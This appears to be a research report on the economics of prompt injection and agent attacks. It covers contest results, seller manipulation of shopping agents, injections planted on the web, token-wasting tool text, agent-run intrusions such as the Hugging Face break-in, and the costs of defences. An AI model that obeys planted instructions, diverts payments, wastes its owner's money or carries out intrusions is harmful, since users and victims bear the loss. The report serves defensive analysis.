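An email agent can act on what it reads, unlike a detector, which only assesses messages. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Microsoft contest that tested how hard it is to manipulate such an agent. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different attack prompts. Participants wrote emails to a simulated user whose agent summarised messages or answered questions about them. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a particular email that the user had not asked for. In the hardest version, that email also had to contain a confidential figure from another message.

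Participants could not see the agent's replies, but the organisers told them which steps of each attack had worked and which defences they faced. Participants lost only time when an attempt failed.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions, or one in 124, got past the defences and made the agent send exactly the right email. A detector caught another 21,400 that would otherwise have succeeded, so without detection about one in 15 would have worked. This comparison is only a rough measure of how much the detectors helped, because participants adapted their emails to the detectors.

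Attacks that got past the detectors were less likely to work on the agent. Under 2% of them produced the email the attacker wanted, compared with about 12% of the detected attacks. Disguising an instruction well enough to pass a detector often meant the agent no longer followed it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared several defences. A text classifier detects wording typical of injections. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the agent can tell it apart from its user's instructions. TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal activity that suggest it has taken on a new task. The last defence uses a second language model to judge each email. The table shows the share of teams that beat each defence at least once in the hardest version of the task, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attempt figures are averages over all versions of the first phase, and the cost assumes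 2 cents per attempt, as in the earlier examples.

| Defence | Share of teams that succeeded | Attempts before the first success | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | $1.78 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | $3.18 |
| Judge model | 32% | 506 | $10.12 |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | – |

These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how many attempts an attacker should expect to need. The number of attempts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge model, almost twice the average.

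Suppose that manipulating an agent is worth $3.20, Heiding and colleagues' estimate of the value of a click. An attacker who spends $10.12 to get past the judge model would then lose money on a single victim, but would make a profit by the fourth if they could reuse the injection on other people's copies of the same agent. The defence therefore has to prevent reuse as well as make the injection hard to find.

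For the second phase, the organisers improved the defences and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences when the agent was GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed so many things at once that the result doesn't show which improvement mattered most.

In the contest, people attacked models that are now old. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed those attacks on other models without adapting them. The attacks got GPT-4o to send an email in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 in 23% when it reasoned at length. They worked in 32% of cases on the hardened Meta-SecAlign-70B, although attacks in standard tests had succeeded against it less than 5% of the time.

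They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the kinds that had worked. GPT-5.4 did not learn from any failures, and its attacks succeeded 90 times against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 times against GPT-5.2. At 2 cents per attack, a success costs 11 cents against GPT-5.4-mini and $1 against GPT-5.2. These prices are not comparable with those in the table, because neither the replays nor the new attacks had to get past a separate detector. The results do show that a program can take over writing the attacks, and that the attacker's cost per success can differ ninefold depending on the target model.

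### Sellers that manipulate buying agents

An attacker can sometimes mislead an agent with false claims instead of planted instructions. An agent that shops for its user, for example, has to read what sellers claim about themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order.

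In one experiment, a business tried to mislead customers' agents through its description, using invented awards, made-up reviews, fear about competitors or planted instructions (prompt injection). These tactics had almost no effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although in the restaurant market a strongly worded injection raised the average number of payments the business received from Gemini to 1.6 out of a possible 3. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Invented awards and reviews also won it extra payments from the two small models.

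As with false news planted for trading agents, additional victims cost the seller almost nothing. Each success is also a payment to the seller, whereas in the phishing estimate only 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. But the dishonest seller earns only the profit on a meal or a repair, has to keep an identifiable account, and may face refunds and bad reviews. The simulated market had no such consequences, so it does not show how long the fraud would remain profitable.

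All the models also had a weakness that an honest seller could exploit. They chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A seller can therefore invest in faster replies rather than better prices. A detector has nothing to find, because the message contains no lie or injection.

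When a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the value customers got from the market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Similarly, in the email contest, GPT-4o-mini was easier to manipulate when it read ten emails at once than when it read two. Agents read everything they are given, but more text can make their decisions worse, and an attacker can easily add text.

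### Which costs disappear

When an AI agent reads the mail instead of a person, the attacker no longer has to get the email noticed. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, only 60 of the 101 participants either claimed their reward within a week or clicked, so some of the others may never have opened the email. In the first phase of the Microsoft contest, about 98% of the attack emails reached the agent's working text. The attacker also doesn't have to wait hours or days for a person to respond.

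Attackers also no longer need to do much of their research on individual victims. A phishing email has to fit the recipient's work and interests, but an injection mainly has to fit the agent and its tools. Tailoring the attack therefore becomes a fixed cost for each product instead of a marginal cost for each person. Some knowledge of the user may still help, for instance in getting the agent to retrieve the email when it searches for a particular subject.

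The attacker still has to deliver the message, so they still face spam filters and the cost of new domains. Finding an injection that works also takes more attempts than getting a person to click. Phishing emails in the German trial got about one click for every ten recipients, while the contest's participants made about 124 submissions per success. After a patch, the attacker may have to search for a working injection again.

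The attacker must also still turn the attack into money, unless the agent can make payments itself. If an agent sends out a confidential figure, the attacker earns nothing until somebody buys or uses it. Spending on defences against this last step therefore makes sense whether the reader is a person or an agent. For human readers, Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the damage after a click, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving each account access only to what it needs. At their click rate, stopping seven out of eight conversions would wipe out the profit from automated personalised emails, even if just as many people clicked. For an agent, the equivalent is to limit which accounts it can reach and what it can pay for without approval.

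## What has been observed in attacks on deployed systems

Tests and trials measure what attackers could do, but evidence of actual attacks comes from web searches for planted instructions, from advertisements on criminal forums and from reconstructions of break-ins. This evidence shows that attempts to manipulate AI systems are common but mostly crude, and that few could have earned anybody money.

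### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google used software to find pages with phrases typical of prompt injections, then used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed what remained. Most of the initial matches were harmless text from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

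The genuine injections were mostly pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, or attempts to make them recommend a business. A few aimed to steal data or delete files from the user's computer. These looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Still, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives an economic explanation, which is that injections used to be difficult and AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions even when compromised, but more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers now use agents to cut their costs. Google therefore expects more injections and better ones.

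Google gave a growth rate but no count. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 crawl, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The table sorts them by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
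|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or make its output worthless | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal which visitors are automated | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Of the 13 injections written to obtain data, nine requested only the operator's instructions to the AI system. Another 157, which the table counts as disruption, were written to make the system run a damaging command. If Google's malicious category was about as large as these two groups combined, or 170 injections, a 32% rise would add about 54 among billions of pages.

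Most site owners seem to have copied their injections, since 54 basic wordings account for 95% of the total. Copying keeps the fixed cost near zero but makes the text easy for a filter to recognise. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. Closed models followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Small open-weight models did so in 4.2% of runs, and in 8% when they received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts a human visitor can't see. A summariser has no tools, so these rates don't show how often an agent would have acted on the injection.

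The number of injections also differs from the number of attempts, because a planted text stays in place and each reading by an AI system is a new attempt, with practically no added work or expense for its author. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. At a success rate of 0.6%, a page that AI systems read 1,000 times would produce six successes, but neither search measured how often AI systems read these pages.

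Both searches probably missed the attackers with the most to gain. Common Crawl leaves out private email, most social media and anything behind a login. Searching for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording, and a site can show an injection only to visitors that look like agents, so a crawler may not collect it.

### Criminal tools and their first targets

Security companies can see some attacks that a web search misses, because they screen the text that goes into their customers' AI systems. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a roughly fivefold rise in detections of long malicious inputs between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts that the company observed. Check Point treats length as a sign of injections hidden in documents or aimed at agents, but length is only indirect evidence of them. The figures cover only the traffic that one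 company sees, and a better detector or a few heavily attacked customers could raise the share without any general increase in attacks. A detection also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Check Point sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if the threat looks serious.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that by the summer of 2026, sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising software that puts injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process one of the examples as intended. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while attacks on people still work well.

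A rough calculation supports that suspicion. Assume that an email with an injection costs one cent to deliver, works 0.6% of the time, as in the web test on closed models, and brings in $3.20 when it succeeds, the value of a phishing click in the earlier estimates. The average profit per email is then 0.9 cents, compared with 28 cents for a personalised phishing email at the German university's click rate. The attacker would have to send more than 16,000 injection emails a month to pay for the subscription. To match the phishing email's profit, each successful injection would have to bring in about $48.

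Criminals have begun adding injections to phishing emails they would send anyway, which costs them almost nothing. In May 2026, Check Point Research relayed reports of phishing campaigns that hid instructions in messages to get them past AI mail filters. Proofpoint mentions a scam web page with hidden instructions for the AI systems that review advertisements. In both cases the AI system screens what reaches people, and the attackers still have to get their money from those people, so they don't have to wait for agents with bank accounts. A company that uses a model to screen mail or advertisements therefore needs to defend the model, even if it can't spend money.

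Criminals' general use of AI is also uneven. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that only a limited number of forum users had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. It also found that offers to hire or partner with specialists who can run AI for others had increased since January 2026. This suggests that skilled labour is still a cost for many criminals, even if computing is cheap.

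### Intrusions run by agents

In the best-documented automated attacks, agents broke into software instead of manipulating a model. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure in July and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

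In a later timeline, Hugging Face identified the intruder as an agent running on several OpenAI models. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agent took over four and a half days, about two and a half of which it spent inside the company's systems. It averaged one action every 22 seconds. A person taking one action a minute would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to do the same number. At an assumed 2 to 10 cents per action, the computing would have cost between $352 and $1,760.

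*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransom attack investigated by Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A human attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, while agents did in under ten hours what Unit 42 estimates would normally take people about two weeks. That is at least eight times faster if two weeks means 80 working hours, or at least 34 times faster if every hour counts. The agents didn't need any previously unknown flaw. An ordinary rule against changing certain code without approval blocked their attempt to plant a back door.

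The attacker also stole keys to the victim's cloud AI service and used the service for further work, so the victim paid for part of the computing. In the cost formulas, this brings the attacker's marginal cost for those steps close to zero. Even with the agents, the attacker still had to negotiate with the victim as the last step.

Check Point Research describes a case of similar scale, in which a single operator used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies with more than 5,000 automated commands.

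These cases are good evidence that an attacker can now get a lot of skilled work done for little money. They don't provide a success rate, because companies investigate and publish the break-ins that worked, and each action is one step in an attack rather than a separate attempt. They also provide little evidence about manipulating models, because a stolen password works every time until somebody changes it, whereas an injection has to influence a model's decision and may fail on the next try.

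Statistics on "attacks on AI" often combine attacks that manipulate a model with attacks that exploit ordinary software flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. In one product, intruders got in through ordinary software flaws, stole credentials and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. They did not have to manipulate a model, so training one to resist injections would not have kept them out.

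### Attacks on the victim's bill

An attacker who can't get money out of an agent may still be able to make its owner spend more by getting the agent to repeat steps, since the owner pays for the tokens used in each repetition. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Max Tokens* with tool servers, the programs that give an agent access to tools such as a search engine or a database. They changed only the text that a server showed the agent. The agent then called the tool repeatedly, writing a long input each time, before it received the result. It still completed most tasks, so its user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

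Across six models and two sets of tasks, the largest increase was on Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was 65.5-fold, from 1,298 tokens per query to 85,037. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, these manipulated queries cost 57 cents and 85 cents each. A company with 10,000 affected queries a day on Mistral Large would pay about $5,700 a day instead of $9.

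Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent, with placeholder results and tasks that needed only one tool, so the multiples may differ in real products. They counted only the tokens the model wrote, but a real bill also includes what the agent rereads at each step, which grows as the exchange gets longer. On the researchers' machines, the attack cut the speed of other users' jobs by about half.

Monitors for harmful content flagged fewer than 3% of the manipulated runs, because the agent was doing nothing forbidden. Limits on tokens or tool calls reduced the damage, but the attack usually still worked and used as much of the allowance as it could. At the same price, a limit of 5,000 tokens would cap the cost of each query at 5 cents. That is still 57 times the normal cost on Mistral Large, but it would ruin few companies.

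The attacker doesn't have to lie to the agent either. In one example from *OverServe* (2026), a tool reported truthfully on the progress of a background job. The agent made 42 calls, an 8.4-fold increase, and 38 of them were status checks. A filter that looks for false statements or planted commands would not flag the tool's reports.

Most criminals gain almost nothing from making a target waste tokens, so V is close to zero for them, though a competitor might want the waste and an extortionist might demand money to stop it. Website owners have a different motive, which is to make unwanted automated visitors give up. Google found a site that tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Most of the disruptive injections in Khodayari and colleagues' count tried to fill a model's output with rubbish, in some cases with enough text to exhaust its working memory. Mild forms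 of this attack are therefore already on the web, put there by people who expect no income from them. A spending limit on each task helps protect a company that runs agents, whatever the attacker's motive.

### Why successes have not kept pace with attempts

The scans and investigations found hardly any thefts through manipulated agents, even though attempts are so cheap. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley addressed an older version of this puzzle. They argued that an attack can be feasible against many people and still lose money, because a mass attack has to be profitable on average over everyone it targets. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts they opened are worth.

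If a guess of this kind opens one account in 10,000 and that account yields $1,000, the average gain is 10 cents per person. The attacker loses 90 cents per person if the research takes $1 worth of work, but makes 5 cents if a program does it for 5 cents. On this reasoning alone, automation should make many neglected attacks profitable, so something else must be limiting them.

Part of the answer is that some costs come with each success instead of each attempt. Let h be the cost of turning one success into money, such as a mule's share or the time it takes to sell stolen data. Then:

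profit = n[p(V − h) − c] − F

If h is larger than V, the attack loses money even when attempts are free. Income is also limited by how many transfers a gang's money mules can handle. If they can handle 100 a week and automation raises the gang's weekly successes from 100 to 2,000, the gang can choose the 100 richest accounts, so its income will rise, but probably not twentyfold.

Attackers who demand ransom or steal computing power don't need money mules, because the victim pays them directly or they use the computing power themselves. This may help explain why automated break-ins have advanced further than the manipulation of AI agents.

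Attackers also exploit far fewer software flaws than they could. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to searches with AI, and says the share of flaws exploited has held steady at about 1.4%. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the share had been 1.9% a year before. Attackers were no more likely to use flaws that AI tools discovered, having used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

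But if the number of published flaws doubles and the exploited share holds steady, attackers are exploiting more flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 495 flaws that attackers had started to use. If the share was still 1.4% in mid-November, the number for the year so far would be about 1,400. The share is the number of newly exploited flaws divided by the number of newly published ones, and the exploited flaws can be years old.

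Vulnerability counts doubled and exploited flaws rose 37%, according to an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research unit, based on the US government's list of exploited flaws (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Its figures show disclosures doubling to 10,000 per month (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

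| Source of the count | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the six months before | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | One year with the next, to autumn 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 with all of 2025 | Monthly number doubled during 2026 | 141, compared with 127 |

At the same pace for a full year, Google's count of 141 would reach about 212, an increase of two-thirds. The three sources use different lists and periods, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but all three show exploitation increasing. In VulnCheck's and Talos's figures, it increased much more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck sells a service that tells customers which flaws to fix first, so it benefits from the finding that few flaws matter.

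These figures support Florêncio and Herley's argument only by analogy, because they count software flaws rather than victims or money. Attackers can use one flaw against thousands of companies, so losses could double while the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

### Late evidence and new spending power

The gap may also be temporary, because evidence of an attack often takes months to appear. For flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median time between publication and listing was 80 days, so much of the evidence on flaws published in May and June had probably not appeared by the end of June. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure.

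One of his comparisons mostly avoids this problem because it tracks each year's flaws for the same length of time. Attackers used about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. That number stayed flat while the number of published flaws grew quickly, which late evidence can't easily explain. The early surge in AI-discovered flaws did not bring a matching rise in fast attacks, although Google's later figures may reflect a change over the summer.

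Successful manipulation of an agent could stay hidden longer than a break-in. Victims of a ransom attack learn of it when they receive the demand, but when a manipulated agent books the wrong flat or pays a dishonest seller, the transaction looks normal. The low number of known thefts is therefore weaker evidence about agents than the vulnerability records are about software.

Agents have also only recently become able to spend money. OpenAI's dots, for example, date from 2026. Such agents raise V and may lower h, and Google expects this change to make injections worthwhile.

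By the earlier rough calculation, an injection that works 0.6% of the time earns as much per email as personalised phishing if the agent can make a $48 purchase without asking and the attacker keeps the full amount. If banks and shops reverse half of the payments, the purchase has to be about $97. At the small models' 4.2% success rate, $7 would be enough without reversals. A company that gives its agent a weaker model to save money should therefore also give it a much lower spending limit.

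Later data should help distinguish these explanations. If late detection is the main reason for the gap, reports over the next year should add many more cases from the first half of 2026. If the reason is instead that attackers struggle to make money from attacks, the count for that period should change little, and losses should rise first among users whose agents can pay without approval.

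## Tests of defences and what they cost to run

Companies that run agents have to choose defences before anyone knows how large the losses will be. Each kind of defence changes a different term in the attacker's profit calculation. Hardened models and screening lower p, decoys raise the cost of each attempt, spending limits lower V, and patches reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make with one discovery. Some of the defender's costs come once, some with every interaction and some only during an attack.

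### Models that resist injection better

Anthropic publishes the success rates of prompt injections against its models by number of attempts. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, uses a test that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI security institutes. The test replays 1,130 attacks from a public competition in 28 scenarios, in which attackers try to steal data, delete files or trigger unwanted payments. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 uses a larger version of the test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

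| Model | First version, 1 attempt | First version, 15 attempts | Enlarged version, 1 attempt | Enlarged version, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between the two versions, so results are comparable only within a version. At an assumed 2 cents per attempt, an attacker who tries each target once pays about $4 per success against Opus 4.8, $10 against Opus 5 and 65 cents against Sol. The defender pays nothing extra per interaction, because the resistance is in the model's weights. Hardening a model is therefore a fixed cost for the developer, and it raises the attacker's cost per success everywhere the model runs.

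Resistance has improved quickly in some settings. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios (11 of 14) by the 200th attempt. Attackers later succeeded in 7 of what seem to be the same 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8, and in 1 against Opus 5.

However, these figures depend heavily on the attacker. For tests of coding agents, Gray Swan trains an adaptive attacker called Shade and gives it 200 attempts per scenario. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Some Anthropic products also use probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table shows the stronger attacker's results with and without probes, for models that reason before they act.

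| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | With probes | Cost per success, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 2.2 cents | 11 cents |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 2.3 cents | 5.9 cents |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 3.5 cents | 16 cents |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 10 cents | 13 cents |

The better attacker cut the cost of a successful attack on Opus 5 by a factor of 34, while the probes raised it by a factor of 5. These figures leave out the cost of training the attacker, which Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this too generous to the attacker to represent real threats, since outsiders rarely know the exact setting an agent works in. Still, a company that saw only the older attacker's results would have put the cost of a successful attack at 75 cents instead of 2 cents.

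### Training on attacks

Developers can also train a model to resist particular attacks, as OpenAI did with the attacks GPT-Red found. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two inexpensive methods on five open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added, and train the model to treat the two alike.

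The first method, output training, teaches the model to reproduce its whole answer to the clean prompt, including the reasoning. The second, activation training, matches the model's internal activity at about six positions just before the answer begins, so the compute needed for training doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. Each method used only about 1,000 examples.

Shah and colleagues then trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model. Attacks on the undefended models succeeded almost every time. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the attacker's success rate was 57.4% after output training and 37.0% after activation training. In one earlier test with fixed attacks, output training had been the better defence, with a success rate of 4.4% compared with 29.6% for activation training. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B, neither method was effective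 against the trained attacker.

At a success rate of 37.0%, the attacker needs 2.7 attempts per success instead of one, which cost about 5 cents instead of 2. That is a small increase in the attacker's cost, though the training is cheap and adds nothing to the cost of later interactions. The training also made the models somewhat less useful. Activation training generally reduced accuracy slightly more than output training did, but output training badly damaged the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning on ordinary tasks.

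### Screening classifiers

A screening classifier is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), defended against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

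Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation needed for screening by checking exchanges in two stages. A linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity, monitors every exchange as the model writes. For a typical mid-sized model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. A second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange only when the probe's score is high. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

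The table compares this system with three predecessors. An exchange classifier is a single model that reads each answer together with the request. The two-stage cascade used a small language model where the final version uses the probe. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

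| System | Computing, relative to the last generation | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' computing, not of the model's. If those classifiers added roughly 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as the first published system did, the new system adds less than 1%. Most of the saving comes from the first stage, because in the two-stage cascade the small language model that read everything used 77% of the computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

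The new system is certainly cheaper to run, but the evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their own version of the last generation refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

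Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. At an assumed $100 an hour, their labour would be worth about $174,000, while 198,000 attempts at 2 cents each would cost about $4,000. The one successful tester took 30 hours, worth $3,000. No tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail. Experts outside the testing programme did find such jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cost of human labour may therefore be a poor guide to what an automated attacker would pay.

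Classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful, because the attacker pays for answers that are more often wrong. Two attacks of a kind that got past the previous generation of classifiers lowered Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the two results suggests that better attacks would reduce accuracy less.

Screening for misuse by customers can make those customers more vulnerable to attacks by third parties. When Anthropic's classifiers for hacking and biology flag a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the coding test with the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the valid responses. Injections succeeded in 9.77% of those responses and in none of the 369 from Fable 5.1. All the stronger attacker's successes in tests of Fable 5.1 also came through Opus 4.8. Anthropic has said it is working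 on the problem.

Customers also lose some of the capability they are paying for. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate the earlier Fable 5, because the older model took over every time on one programming benchmark. Refusal rates do not include this loss, since the customer still gets an answer.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Screening text is difficult because an injection can take almost any form, whereas dangerous actions are fewer and easier to recognise. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes on incoming material with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

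Anthropic tested auto mode in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Injections against Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, but in only one of 1,290 with auto mode. The attacker's price per success would rise from about 6 cents to $26. On Opus 5, auto mode reduced the success rate from 3.70% to zero. Zero successes in 129 scenarios are still compatible with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios. The test also seems to have used attacks that professionals developed on an older model, rather than an attacker trained to get past auto mode.

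Anthropic had earlier reported that improved safeguards on its browser extension lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, so an attacker would need about six times as many attempts per success. Auto mode reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 nearly 400-fold, although the tests differed.

Some limits don't rely on a model's judgement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system based on information-flow control. In such a system, ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about where it may go. For example, a rule might stop an agent that has read a stranger's email from sending files outside the company. Rewording the email doesn't change its origin, so extra attempts don't help the attacker. The drawback is that the rule also stops the agent from sending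 a file to a new customer who emails to ask for one.

Companies often let the user approve such exceptions, which takes time. If a service has 10 million interactions a day and 1% of them require a ten-second approval, users spend about 278 hours a day on approvals, worth about $5,600 at $20 an hour. The company doesn't pay for this time directly, but users who approve dozens of harmless actions are likely to stop reading the requests.

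A spending limit is cheaper, but a weaker model needs a lower limit. If a successful injection costs the attacker $10, a limit of $10 per task on spending without approval removes the profit. If an injection costs 11 cents, as it did for the stronger Shade attacker against Opus 5 with probes, the limit would have to be 11 cents, which is too low for shopping. The company then needs approvals for nearly every payment, or a way to reverse payments.

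### Decoys

Decoys are fake accounts, files or passwords that have no legitimate use, so any contact with them suggests an intruder. They used to serve mainly as alarms, but an alarm alone may come too late against an automated intruder. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that agents reached a critical action in 14 minutes on average, leaving defenders about eight minutes to respond. Tracebit, which sells decoys, has therefore tested some that also mislead the attacking agent.

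Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 simulated attacks on an Amazon cloud account by agents using seven models. Each agent started with few permissions and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as stealing protected data or gaining more control. All the test accounts contained ordinary decoys that served as alarms. Some also contained up to nine kinds of misleading material, including time-wasting tasks and a fake security report that described real targets as traps.

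With all nine in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23, and the share of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 99% to 19%. SecurityWeek's report *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a cut in attack success of "up to 91%", but 91% is the average fall in objectives. For the six models with complete cost records, model spending per objective rose about 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10.

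Most of the 23-fold increase in cost per success comes from far fewer runs succeeding. Spending per run rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times. An attacker who expects to earn thousands of dollars from a company's cloud account won't give up over $31. As Tracebit acknowledges, some attackers have plenty of time and money, so keeping agents from reaching their objectives matters more than raising attackers' costs.

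The delay also gives the people or programs that respond to the alarm time to shut the intruder out. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 runs without the misleading material and in none of the 70 runs with it.

Stronger models were harder to fool. Three Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber went from 39 successes in 40 runs to none. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, but its average run time rose from 9 minutes to 81 and its average cost per run from $5.55 to $21.77. Its spending per objective rose from about $2.30 to $20, nearly ninefold rather than 23-fold. These differences are rough estimates because each model had about ten runs in each condition.

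Another decoy system had a much smaller effect. *AgentTrap* (2026) reports that its decoys reduced the share of successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%, which raises the cost per success by only about a fifth. The decoys also captured the attacking agent's access key in 18.8% of runs, and did so more often when the agent ran on a lighter model. Each attack in that test targeted one known flaw, whereas Tracebit's agents had to explore a large account and choose among leads, which gives decoys more chances to mislead them.

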